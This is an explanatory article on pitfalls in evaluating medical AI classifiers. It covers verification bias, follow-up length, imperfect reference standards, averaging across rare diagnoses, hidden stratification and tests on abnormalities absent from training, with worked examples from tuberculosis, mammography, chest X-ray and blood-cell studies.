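Dong and colleagues also report that the AI recognised every confirmed stomach cancer in its group, along with 91.9% of high-grade lesions and 57.1% of low-grade ones. But pathologists can confirm only what an endoscopist has biopsied, so a cancer that both the endoscopist and the AI overlooked would not count as a miss.

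Verification bias arises when a classifier's result affects who gets the definitive test. If doctors biopsied only the 1,080 flagged people in the 10,000-person example, they would find 90 cancers. The classifier's sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because the 10 people whose cancer it missed would never have a biopsy. The PPV would still be correct because it depends only on flagged people.

Usually a few unflagged people do get tested. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a scan:

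| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, and its specificity was 58%. The last column shows the results if the biopsied people are typical of everyone with the same scan result. In that case, the scan found only 67 of 117 cases, so its sensitivity falls to 57%, while its specificity rises to 91%.

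### Measuring the bias in tuberculosis screening

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, estimated how much untested people affect the evaluation of qXR, a commercial AI program that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis from 0 to 1. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda with portable X-rays and asked for sputum only from those who scored above a threshold. A laboratory then tested the sputum for the bacterium's DNA. The threshold was 0.1 for most of the study, and 83% of those screened scored below it.

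Sung and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of the low scorers had tuberculosis. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. They also tried 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence. The first row below follows from their figures, and the other two are their own estimates. All three rows use the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5.

| People below 0.1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
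|---|---|---|
| Left out | 88% | 68% |
| 0.1% have tuberculosis | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| 0.3% have tuberculosis | 65.6% | 94.8% |

Leaving out the untested people would overstate sensitivity by 9 to 22 percentage points. The true figure is probably nearer 79% than 66%, because people with clear X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the population as a whole. But changing the assumed rate of tuberculosis among untested people by only two per thousand changes sensitivity by more than 13 points. Under the study's original rule, only people scoring above 0.5 were asked for sputum. If that rule had stayed in place and only tested people had been counted, sensitivity at 0.5 would have been 100%.

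A South African study suggests the same, though less precisely. Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* that another program, CAD4TB, had a sensitivity of 96.7% among tested people and 89.0% when a statistical model included everyone. The intervals for the two estimates overlap.

Researchers often have little choice but to leave untested people out. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) excluded 33,284 participants in a Lesotho survey because they had no sputum result.

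### Testing a sample of the unflagged

The most direct remedy is to give everyone the definitive test. If that costs too much, *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a random sample of the people the program did not flag and weighting their results. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this approach in simulations of programs that search electronic health records for a diagnosis. Ignoring that flagged and unflagged patients were checked unequally overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average. A planned sample of unflagged patients reduced the error to about 0.005.

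Sampling removes the bias, but the estimate can still be very imprecise when the disease is rare. In the 10,000-person example, testers might check a tenth of the 8,920 unflagged people. The classifier missed 10 sick people, so the sample would contain one of them on average:

| Missed cases in the sample | Probability | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% |

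Even after testing 892 people who are almost all healthy, there is a one-in-three chance of concluding that the classifier misses nobody. More elaborate statistical corrections have the same weakness because they also rely on the few missed cases that someone happened to find. They need a further assumption if doctors, rather than a random draw, chose whom to test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes a common assumption, that the choice depended only on the classifier's result and on recorded characteristics such as age. A doctor who orders a biopsy because a patient looks unwell breaks that assumption unless the records note how the patient looked.

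### Waiting to see who falls ill

Doctors can't biopsy thousands of women with normal mammograms, even as a sample, so researchers follow the women and count cancers that appear later, including interval cancers.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* did this for 249,402 screenings in Denmark, with two years of follow-up. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The last row shows that match, and the first row shows how the same readings would have looked without follow-up.

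| Cancers counted | AI | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,166 of 1,476 (79%) | 1,252 of 1,476 (85%) |
| Found at screening or within two years | 1,292 of 2,033 (64%) | 1,291 of 2,033 (64%) |

Without follow-up, both sensitivities are too high, and the AI appears worse than the radiologist. Radiologists decided which women to recall, so a cancer that only the AI noticed could not be found at screening, and the AI's detection would have counted as a false alarm.

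The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. In Swedish mammography data, Schurz and colleagues found that the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up, 73% with two, 54% with three and 33% with four. They recommend at least three years for comparing AI with radiologists, because with shorter follow-up the radiologists consistently did better. At three years the two were about equal, but that doesn't prove the comparison was fair, since nobody knows whether they are equally good.

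Longer follow-up also counts cancers that had not yet formed, or were too small to see, when the mammogram was taken. A low sensitivity after several years therefore does not necessarily mean that the mammograms were read poorly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, with 39 months of follow-up, Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54% and the first human reader had 44%. Neither figure is comparable with one from a study that ended follow-up after a year.

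Follow-up can introduce a different bias if it replaces the definitive test only for people with negative results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A scan that missed a small clot would then count as a correct negative if the clot dissolved by itself.

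### Second readers and expert panels

A second opinion helps when the definitive test depends on judgement, as it does for pathology slides and many scans. Suppose each reader finds 90% of the sick people in the 10,000-person example and wrongly labels 1% of the healthy ones. One reader alone would label 90 sick and 99 healthy people as diseased. If two readers work separately and a third settles their disagreements, about 97 of the 100 sick people and only 3 healthy ones would be labelled as diseased. The third reader would review only about 214 cases.

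Real readers do less well than this because they tend to misjudge the same ambiguous cases. Even so, many studies use only one reader. Of the 16 studies in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, five relied on the original clinical report alone. In another, the AI's output had influenced the reference standard, and the reviewers left that study out of their meta-analysis. Expert panels should therefore work without seeing the classifier's result, and testers should also send them cases where the classifier and the label agree. If panels reviewed only the disagreements, every correction would favour the classifier, and mistakes that the two share would remain.

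Adding more readers can't correct a diagnosis when the definitive test misses the disease. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, tested 483 people in South Africa who lived with a tuberculosis patient, whether or not they had symptoms. A routine test of one sputum sample detected tuberculosis in only 7 of the 23 people who had it at the start. Finding the other 16 took extra samples and laboratory cultures.

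More than 30% of the people the AI programs flagged despite a negative routine test were later diagnosed with tuberculosis. An evaluation that used the routine test as its answer key would have counted all of them as false alarms. Some may have fallen ill only during the follow-up, which lasted a median of 4.6 years, but the extra samples show that others already had the disease.

*Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* (Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical model to estimate what share of tuberculosis cases sputum tests detected in Kenya. The estimate was 97% among people who had been coughing for at least two weeks, but about 70% overall. The sputum tests, which serve as the reference standard, therefore miss a larger share of cases among people without a long-standing cough, whom screening is meant to reach.

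## What do averages over many diseases hide?

Sensitivity, PPV and AUROC each measure a classifier's performance on one disease. Many classifiers cover dozens of diseases, and researchers usually average the results into one figure to compare classifiers. The three common ways of averaging give very different weight to tail classes, the least frequent diagnoses.

Suppose there are $K$ diagnoses, $n_c$ test cases have diagnosis $c$, and the classifier recognises $\text{TP}_c$ of them. Two of the averages for sensitivity are:

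$$\text{micro}=\frac{\sum_c \text{TP}_c}{\sum_c n_c},\qquad \text{macro}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\frac{\text{TP}_c}{n_c}$$

A micro average pools all the cases before computing the metric, so every case counts equally. A macro average is the plain mean of the results for each diagnosis, so every diagnosis counts equally. A weighted average instead weights each diagnosis's result by its number of cases, $n_c$. The weighted and micro averages are identical for sensitivity, because the $n_c$ cancel, but they can differ slightly for F1.

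In this invented example, a classifier sorts 1,000 X-rays, each with one diagnosis, and never answers "tumour":

| True diagnosis | X-rays | Called normal | Called pneumonia | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 880 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.976 |
| Pneumonia | 90 | 18 | 72 | 80.0% | 0.774 |
| Tumour | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Micro average | | | | 95.2% | 0.952 |
| Weighted average | | | | 95.2% | 0.948 |
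| Macro average | | | | 59.3% | 0.583 |

If the classifier learned to recognise eight of the ten tumours, its micro-averaged sensitivity would rise by less than one point and its macro-averaged sensitivity by 27 points.

The macro average is the better warning, but it weakens as the number of diagnoses grows. With 40 diagnoses, missing every case of one of them lowers macro-averaged sensitivity by at most 2.5 percentage points. A macro average of 59% could also come from a classifier that finds 59% of the cases of each disease, so it doesn't show which diseases the classifier misses most.

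### Accuracy and balanced accuracy on blood cells

The balanced accuracy of a multiclass classifier is the macro average of its sensitivity. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2024) reports both ordinary and balanced accuracy on CytoData, a collection of blood-cell images with 103 to 1,425 images per class.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
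|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.42% | 76.89% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.74% | 80.69% |
| CytoDiffusion | 86.48% | 85.27% |

The first two are standard image networks. CytoDiffusion adds random noise to an encoded image, tries to predict that noise once for each cell type, and chooses the type that gives the smallest error. Its developers also wanted it to detect cell types absent from its training.

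ViT-B/16 is 2 points behind CytoDiffusion on accuracy but 8 points behind on balanced accuracy. Accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy only when a classifier tends to do better on the larger classes. ViT-B/16's accuracy is 7.5 points higher than its balanced accuracy, so it tends to do worse on the less common cells, but these averages don't show which ones.

CytoDiffusion doesn't have an advantage on every collection. On Raabin-WBC, another set of blood-cell images, EfficientNetV2-M had the highest accuracy and balanced accuracy. CytoDiffusion had the lowest accuracy of the three models (96.43%) but the second-highest balanced accuracy (97.93%), so it did slightly better on the smaller classes.

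### Forty labels on a chest X-ray

The CXR-LT competitions test classifiers on long lists of chest X-ray findings, many of them rare. Their main metric is mean average precision (mAP), the unweighted mean of each label's average precision. The lists also include a few non-disease labels, such as "normal" and "support devices".

The 2023 edition had 26 labels and a best mAP of 0.372. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes the next edition, which had 40 labels in its main task and a best mAP of 0.281. The 2024 winner scored 0.371 on the 26 labels from 2023, so the drop came from the labels the organisers had added rather than from worse classifiers.

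*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a best mAP of 0.585 across the latest edition's 30 labels. That score isn't evidence of progress either, because the hospitals, the labels and the reference standard all changed. Radiologists reviewed the 2026 test labels, whereas software extracted the labels for the main 2024 test from written reports.

The table shows mAP for findings grouped by how common they are. I left out the "normal" label, which the organisers put in its own group in 2026.

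| Share of X-rays with the finding | 2024 winner | 2026 winner | 2026 runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 0.567 | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.263 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.136 (all under 1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 |
| Under 0.1% | | 0.826 | 0.328 |
| All labels | 0.281 | 0.585 | 0.483 |

Part of the drop in mAP from common to rare findings occurs because average precision depends on prevalence. A classifier that separated positives from negatives equally well for every finding would still have a lower mAP on the rare ones.

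Miss rates don't have that problem, and they are also high. The 2024 winner missed 15% of positive labels by the micro average and 53% by the macro average. It missed more than half the positive X-rays for 22 of the 40 labels, including tuberculosis (76% missed) and pulmonary embolism (all missed). Lower thresholds for the rare findings would catch some of these cases, but they would help little with embolism, because its average precision was only 0.012 and a plain X-ray seldom shows a clot clearly.

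Rarity alone does not explain a high miss rate. The same classifier missed only 11% of cases of subcutaneous emphysema, an uncommon finding in which air under the skin leaves visible dark streaks.

### A lead that rests on a handful of images

The 2026 winner scored 0.826 on the six rarest findings, higher than its score on common ones. The results for each label in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* show that most of the winner's lead came from these six. On the other 24 labels, the winner averaged 0.525 and the runner-up 0.522.

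The likely reason is that the test set of 1,400 X-rays had very few positive images for these findings. When a finding has only one positive image, its average precision is 1 divided by that image's rank. For hydropneumothorax, a mixture of air and fluid around the lung, the six leading teams scored 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008. These scores are consistent with a single positive X-ray that the winner ranked first and the runner-up ranked about 77th. If so, one image accounts for about a third of the winner's lead. The scores for four of the other five findings are consistent with two or three positive images each.

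The organisers' confidence intervals reflect this only in part. They resampled the test images 1,000 times and left a finding out of the average whenever a resample contained no positive image of it. The runner-up's interval, 0.473 to 0.543, extends much further above its score of 0.483 than below it, probably because many resamples dropped findings on which it had scored close to zero. Resampling also cannot show how either classifier would rank a second patient with hydropneumothorax.

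*Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), the winning team's paper, defends the macro average because it gives all labels equal weight and so better reflects performance on rare findings. Equal weight does keep common findings from dominating the average, but it also means that a label with one test image counts as much as a label with hundreds.

### Frequent, medium and tail groups

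A common compromise is to average separately within groups of diseases of similar frequency. *GazeLT* (Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls a diagnosis "head" if the training data include more than 1,000 patients with it, "medium" for 100 to 1,000 and "tail" for fewer than 100.

GazeLT is a training method that uses recordings of radiologists' eye movements. Radiologists may look first at an obvious abnormality and only later at an incidental one, so a teacher network learns where they looked during each quarter of the reading time. A second network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features and, when in use, takes only the X-ray as input. The table shows the average share of images recognised in a test set from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, with equal numbers of images for every diagnosis.

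| Training | Head | Medium | Tail | All diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.4% |
| Final layer retrained on balanced classes | 43.3% | 37.4% | 30.0% | 36.9% |
| GazeLT | 40.4% | 41.1% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

It is hard to tell from the overall figure of 16.4% that ordinary training produced a classifier that recognises almost nothing outside the head group. The table also shows that most of the improvement in the tail came without eye-tracking. The percentages are consistent with 30 test images for each of the four tail diagnoses. If that is the number, the three methods recognised 2, 36 and 50 of the 120 tail images.

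Some of the ordinary network's failure may come only from the mix of diagnoses in its training data. Each diagnosis is equally common in the test set, so adjusting the network's scores for that mix might correct some of its errors on rare diagnoses without retraining.

Tail results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define the tail differently. In CXR-LT 2024, the tail included every finding present in less than 1% of about 259,000 training images. A finding with 2,000 images could be in the tail there, while GazeLT would put a diagnosis with that many patients in the head.

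Results by group and by class can also show that a method improved one measure but worsened another. Patel and Jha tested their whole-video method for capsule endoscopy on GALAR, a collection in which the four rarest findings range from ulcers (0.17% of frames) to inflammatory bowel disease (0.0004%). Compared with averaging neighbouring frames, the method raised average sensitivity to these four from 1.9% to 6.0% but lowered their average PPV from 12.2% to 8.0%. Macro-averaged F1 hid both changes, rising only from 0.198 to 0.200.

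The fall in PPV is less certain than the gain in sensitivity because PPV varied widely between the two halves of the data. On the other collection, Kvasir-Capsule, PPV rose slightly, from 1.7% to 2.2%.

The results for single findings in GALAR show who gained and who lost. Here the comparison is with simply taking the highest-scoring class for each frame:

| Finding | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|
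| Foreign body | 0% to 8.3% |
| Erythema (reddened lining) | 7.6% to 15.6% |
| Ulcer | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0% both times (14 test frames) |
| Polyp | down 2.2 points |
| Angiectasia (fragile blood vessels) | down 1.6 points |

In a macro average, a point gained on foreign bodies offsets a point lost on polyps. A clinic might well reject that trade-off, because polyps can turn into cancer.

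### Dangerous subtypes inside a class

A full table of results by diagnosis can still hide a failure, because one diagnosis may cover several kinds of disease. Suppose 10 of the 100 sick people in the 10,000-person example have a fast-growing form. If the classifier finds 88 of the other 90 but only 2 of these 10, its sensitivity is still 90%, but it misses 80% of the cases that matter most. This problem is called hidden stratification, and it occurs when a class contains unlabelled subtypes and the classifier does much worse on one of them.

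Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named the problem for medical imaging in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020). Their best-known experiment concerned pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Many of the positive X-rays in the public ChestX-ray14 collection show patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so it had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the treatment. It was weakest on patients without a drain, for whom an alarm is most useful.

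They found similar gaps on X-rays of hip fractures and on a collection of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Classifiers were most likely to do badly on subtypes that were rare, hard to see or badly labelled, or that lacked an easy clue, such as the drain, found in the rest of the class.

Testers can look for subtypes that a classifier handles poorly in several ways. Specialists can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test cases accordingly, which is reliable but slow and finds only the subtypes they thought of. They can also look for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, though a rare subtype may leave too few mistakes to form one. A program can group similar images and check whether errors concentrate in some of the groups.

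Later research has mostly used automatic methods to find subgroups on which a classifier does poorly. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, grouped the images within each class by the network's internal features, then retrained the network to do better on its worst group. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested a search method called Domino on 1,235 weak subgroups they already knew about, in photographs and medical data. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. An automatic search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that no such subgroup exists, and there is no good substitute for labelling the cases of a known dangerous subtype.

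The CXR-LT data suggest that results for a broad label can hide much worse results for specific forms of the abnormality. The 2024 winner missed 7% of X-rays labelled atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), but its separate outputs for two particular forms, lobar and rounded atelectasis, missed every case. It missed 36% of fractures in general and 96% of clavicle fractures. These figures don't prove hidden stratification, because the general outputs may still have flagged some of those patients, but someone who saw only the general results would have no reason to check for it.

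The healthy class can also contain hidden subtypes. In earlier data, "no finding" meant only that none of the listed findings was present, so Lin and colleagues replaced it with a "normal" label for X-rays whose reports mention no heart or lung abnormality. In the 2026 training data, an X-ray whose only abnormality is not on the list has a negative label for all 30 categories. Dong and colleagues warn against treating such X-rays as confirmed normals, but training on them still teaches a network to give low scores to their unlisted abnormalities.

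### Findings left out of the table

The rarest findings sometimes disappear from the results. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, trained classifiers on X-rays of the clavicle, elbow and thumb, with a total of 80 labels. Their main tables give AUROC only for the 29 labels with at least ten positive cases in both the internal and the external test set. The elbow had 29 labels of its own, and its macro-averaged AUROC of 0.80 covers 9 of them. The researchers also set out to label soft-tissue masses, which can be tumours, but these tables omit them.

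Kreutzer and colleagues chose the cut-off to balance reliable AUROC estimates against broad coverage, and they list the exclusions as a limitation. Their concern about reliability is valid. If a classifier finds four of five cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 38% to 96%, and the hydropneumothorax result in CXR-LT 2026 shows that a label with almost no cases can distort an average. Patel and Jha dropped 3 of the 14 classes in Kvasir-Capsule for a similar reason. Each came from a single patient, so no split of the data could put it in both training and testing.

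This justifies excluding such labels from the average, but not from the reported results. Even a few cases can reveal a serious failure. For example, a classifier that finds none of five cases almost certainly has a sensitivity below 50%. Excluding the labels also tends to make the classifier look better than it is, since Kreutzer and colleagues found lower sensitivity for rare findings.

Researchers can avoid both problems by averaging only the labels with enough cases, stating how many labels the average covers, and listing the rest as plain counts, such as "found 1 of 4, with 12 false alarms". A label with no positive test cases should also have a row, marked "untested".

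## How is a classifier tested on abnormalities absent from its training?

Testers can leave a known abnormality out of a classifier's training data, then include it in the test to see how the classifier responds. They do this because they can't collect cases of an abnormality that nobody has described. A results table won't show that such an abnormality is missing, because it can mark a disease "untested" only if someone has listed it.

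### Why an unfamiliar case gets a familiar label

A classifier that picks one diagnosis from a list usually turns its raw outputs $a_1,\dots,a_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The probabilities of the listed diagnoses always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "something else". They also depend only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of 11, 8 and 7 give the first diagnosis a probability of 94%, and so do outputs of 1, −2 and −3, even if the lower numbers mean that the image matches all three diagnoses badly.

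A chest X-ray network that scores each finding separately can score every finding low when the X-ray shows a disease absent from its training. A doctor would read these scores as a normal X-ray and could miss the disease.

A common remedy is to let the classifier abstain. It calculates an anomaly score for each case and refers any case above a threshold to a doctor without giving a diagnosis. The simplest score is one minus the highest probability, which would fail in the example above because the highest probability is 94% either way. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenMIBOOD* that networks are often highly confident about unfamiliar images even when their answers are entirely wrong. The paper compares 24 ways of detecting such images without changing how the network is trained.

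Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on chest X-rays in *CheXseen*. They trained one network after removing every X-ray with any of six findings, including fractures, lung lesions and pneumothorax. The remaining X-rays showed either no disease or only one or more of three common findings: consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. They trained a second network on all the X-rays but removed the labels for the six findings. They kept the "no disease" label, so an X-ray with only a fracture still counted as not normal.

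Both networks then had to separate diseased from disease-free X-rays in a test set of 500 studies. When only hidden findings were present, the first network's AUROC was 0.028 lower than the second's (95% interval 0.011 to 0.047). When a hidden finding appeared together with a familiar one, the gap was only 0.004. Shi and colleagues conclude that a network is likely to report "no disease" when an unfamiliar disease appears alone. The drop in AUROC is modest and doesn't measure how many patients would be missed. Even so, developers who have X-rays of diseases they can't name or don't want to label should include them in training as "not normal".

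Shi and colleagues also trained detectors for the six hidden findings on the networks' internal features, reaching an AUROC of about 0.87. These detectors learned from 200 studies in which radiologists had labelled those findings, so the result shows how well a network can learn a disease from a few examples rather than how well it can detect one absent from its training.

### Hiding a cell type

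Deltadahl and colleagues tested CytoDiffusion, their blood-cell classifier, on hidden cell types. The procedure works for any classifier with several known classes:

1. Choose a known abnormal class as the stand-in and remove all its images from the training and validation data.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining classes.
3. Build a test set from all the removed images and a held-back share of the familiar ones.
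4. Calculate an anomaly score for every test image.
5. Measure how well the score separates the two groups, using AUROC and the sensitivity and specificity at a threshold.

The two stand-ins were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, and erythroblasts, immature red cells that normally stay in the bone marrow. The researchers ran the same test on a ViT image network for comparison.

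CytoDiffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. The noise $\epsilon$ goes into a compressed version of the cell image, $z_0$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives at noise level $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ makes one prediction for each cell type $c$, with that type's label as an extra input. The right label should make the prediction better, because it narrows down what the clean cell looks like. In symbols, the type with the smallest average error is:

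$$\hat c=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. A single draw of noise gives an unreliable comparison, so the program repeats the process with fresh noise and drops a cell type once its errors are clearly larger than the best type's. This takes 42 rounds and 1.8 seconds per cell on average.

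The 2024 preprint by Deltadahl and colleagues explains how these errors become an anomaly score. The program divides each cell type's error by the average error across all types. It takes the average gap between the smallest error and the others, then subtracts the average gap among the others. A low result means that no type stands out, which marks the cell as an anomaly. These invented errors show the calculation:

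| | Errors for four cell types | Best to others | Among the others | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cell | 0.70, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar cell | 0.95, 1.00, 1.02, 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A cell unlike anything in the training data might produce large errors for every type, but dividing by the average hides how large they are. The cell could then look familiar if the error for one type were slightly smaller than the rest. Softmax probabilities have much the same weakness.

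The results nevertheless strongly favour CytoDiffusion:

| Hidden cell type | Hidden images | CytoDiffusion AUROC | ViT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasts | 5,036 | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Erythroblasts | 1,513 | 0.990 | 0.916 |

The AUROCs for blasts come from the preprint. The version published in 2025 adds that CytoDiffusion detected blasts with a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 96.2%, while the ViT's sensitivity was 28.1%.

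Part of the gap may come from the score rather than the network. The preprint applied the same gap calculation to the ViT's raw outputs, and one of the many other scores might have suited that network better.

The ViT's two results also show that the outcome depends heavily on which class is hidden to stand in for an unknown abnormality. A team that had hidden only erythroblasts would have concluded that the ViT detects unfamiliar cells fairly well. CytoDiffusion did well both times, but blasts and erythroblasts are known cell types that haematologists can tell from other cells by eye. An abnormality that nobody has described may have escaped notice because it looks ordinary, so it could be harder to detect. Hiding each class in turn and reporting the worst result would be a harder test, but it would still use only classes that people can recognise.

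The test also requires control over all of the network's training data. CytoDiffusion starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on pictures from the web, some of which may have shown blasts. The problem is larger for general-purpose models that accept both text and images. Testers can measure how well such a model does on rare findings, but they usually can't establish that a finding was absent from its training.

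### False alarms per smear

The AUROC of 0.982 is for single cells, but a laboratory reports on whole blood smears. The collection that Deltadahl and colleagues assembled has 559,808 cell images from 2,904 smears, or about 193 cells per smear. At a specificity of 96.2%, the program would flag about seven cells in a smear of that size with no blasts. If errors on different cells were independent, more than 999 in 1,000 healthy smears would have at least one flagged cell.

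The next table applies the published sensitivity and specificity to different assumed shares of blasts. The smear size comes from a different collection, so the numbers are only a guide.

| Share of cells that are blasts | Blasts per smear | Blasts flagged | False alarms | Flagged cells that are blasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 2% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 19% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 56% |

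In the preprint's test set, by contrast, roughly 70% of the cells were blasts, because the set included all 5,036 blasts and about 2,200 familiar cells. With that mix, 98% of flagged cells would be blasts.

A laboratory could refer only the smears with unusually many flagged cells. This would work reasonably well at 5% blasts, where a smear would have about 16 flagged cells on average, compared with 7 in a healthy one. At 1% blasts the average would be only 9, and chance variation would hide most of the difference.

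The other option is a stricter threshold. Limiting false alarms to one per ten healthy smears would require a specificity of about 99.95%. If the scores of familiar cells and blasts followed two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.982 would then detect a little over a third of the blasts.

### Learning only what normal looks like

CytoDiffusion learns several known cell types. A one-class method learns from normal cases alone and scores each new case by how far it departs from them. Deep support vector data description (DSVDD), for example, trains a network $\varphi$ to place normal cells close to a fixed centre $m$, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from it:

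$$s(x)=\|\varphi(x)-m\|^2$$

In *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues tested this idea on bone-marrow cells. They treated lymphocytes, a common white blood cell, as normal and pooled seven less common cell types as abnormal, including basophils, hairy cells and immature lymphocytes. They trained DSVDD on 9,185 lymphocytes, then used it to rank 7,873 other lymphocytes mixed with 2 to 396 abnormal cells. They counted the abnormal cells among the 400 highest-scoring cells, a number they thought an expert could realistically review.

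They also trained two classifiers using abnormal cells. One had a correct label for every cell. The other had only "weak" labels, which show whether a batch contains any abnormal cells but not which ones they are. The last column gives the average number of abnormal cells in a random selection of 400 cells.

| Abnormal share of mixed training batches | Abnormal cells in the test | DSVDD | Weak labels | Full labels | Random choice |
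|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 396 | 49.0 | 121.0 | 223.0 | 19.2 |
| 5% | 198 | 24.1 | 38.6 | 84.2 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 40 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05% | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that DSVDD is the strongest of the methods that don't use cell-by-cell labels when abnormal cells make up 1% or less. The table supports this at 1% and 0.5%, but DSVDD found only about 13% of the abnormal cells, two to three times as many as a random choice would. A second one-class method, DROC, found 2.1 of the 40 abnormal cells at 1%, no better than chance.

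DSVDD also did not improve as abnormal cells became rarer. It found 12% to 14% of them in each of the first four rows, as expected of a method that never trains on abnormal cells. The other classifiers got worse because they had fewer abnormal cells to train on, from 910 in the first row to 5 in the last. Even with 90 such cells, the fully labelled classifier found nearly twice as many as DSVDD. The last two rows, where it appears to do worse than DSVDD, rest on four and two test cells, too few for a meaningful comparison.

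About a third of the test cells counted as abnormal (133 of 396) are basophils, which healthy people also have. The experiment therefore measures how well a method detects cells that aren't lymphocytes, which is only loosely related to detecting cancer.

A second experiment used mouth smears in which nobody had labelled individual cells. Two experts looked at the 100 highest-scoring cells from each of four cancer patients and marked the suspicious ones. In Chatterjee and colleagues' table, the two experts' marks total 190 for the classifier with weak labels and 168 for DSVDD, which contradicts their statement that DSVDD had the highest counts on average. DSVDD was, however, ahead on two patients and behind on only one. The experts also disagreed widely. For one patient, the cytologist marked 18 of the cells selected by DSVDD and the cytotechnologist marked 63.

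### Near and far anomalies

Benchmarks that run many methods on many kinds of anomaly show how much results vary. In *BMAD*, Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 15 methods, most of which learn only from normal images. One of them, PatchCore, stores features of normal images and scores a new image by how far its features are from the nearest stored ones.

| Images | PatchCore AUROC | Best AUROC of the 15 methods |
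|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, three diseases | 0.986 | 0.986 (PatchCore) |
| Brain MRI, tumours | 0.917 | 0.917 (PatchCore) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.761 | 0.832 (CS-Flow) |
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer spread | 0.693 | 0.775 (MKD) |
| Liver CT, tumours | 0.603 | 0.723 (SimpleNet) |

PatchCore was almost perfect on the retinal dataset but not far above chance on another. A developer who reported only the retinal result would badly mislead readers about how PatchCore handles unfamiliar disease in general. DSVDD also varied, from 0.54 on liver scans to 0.87 on brain scans.

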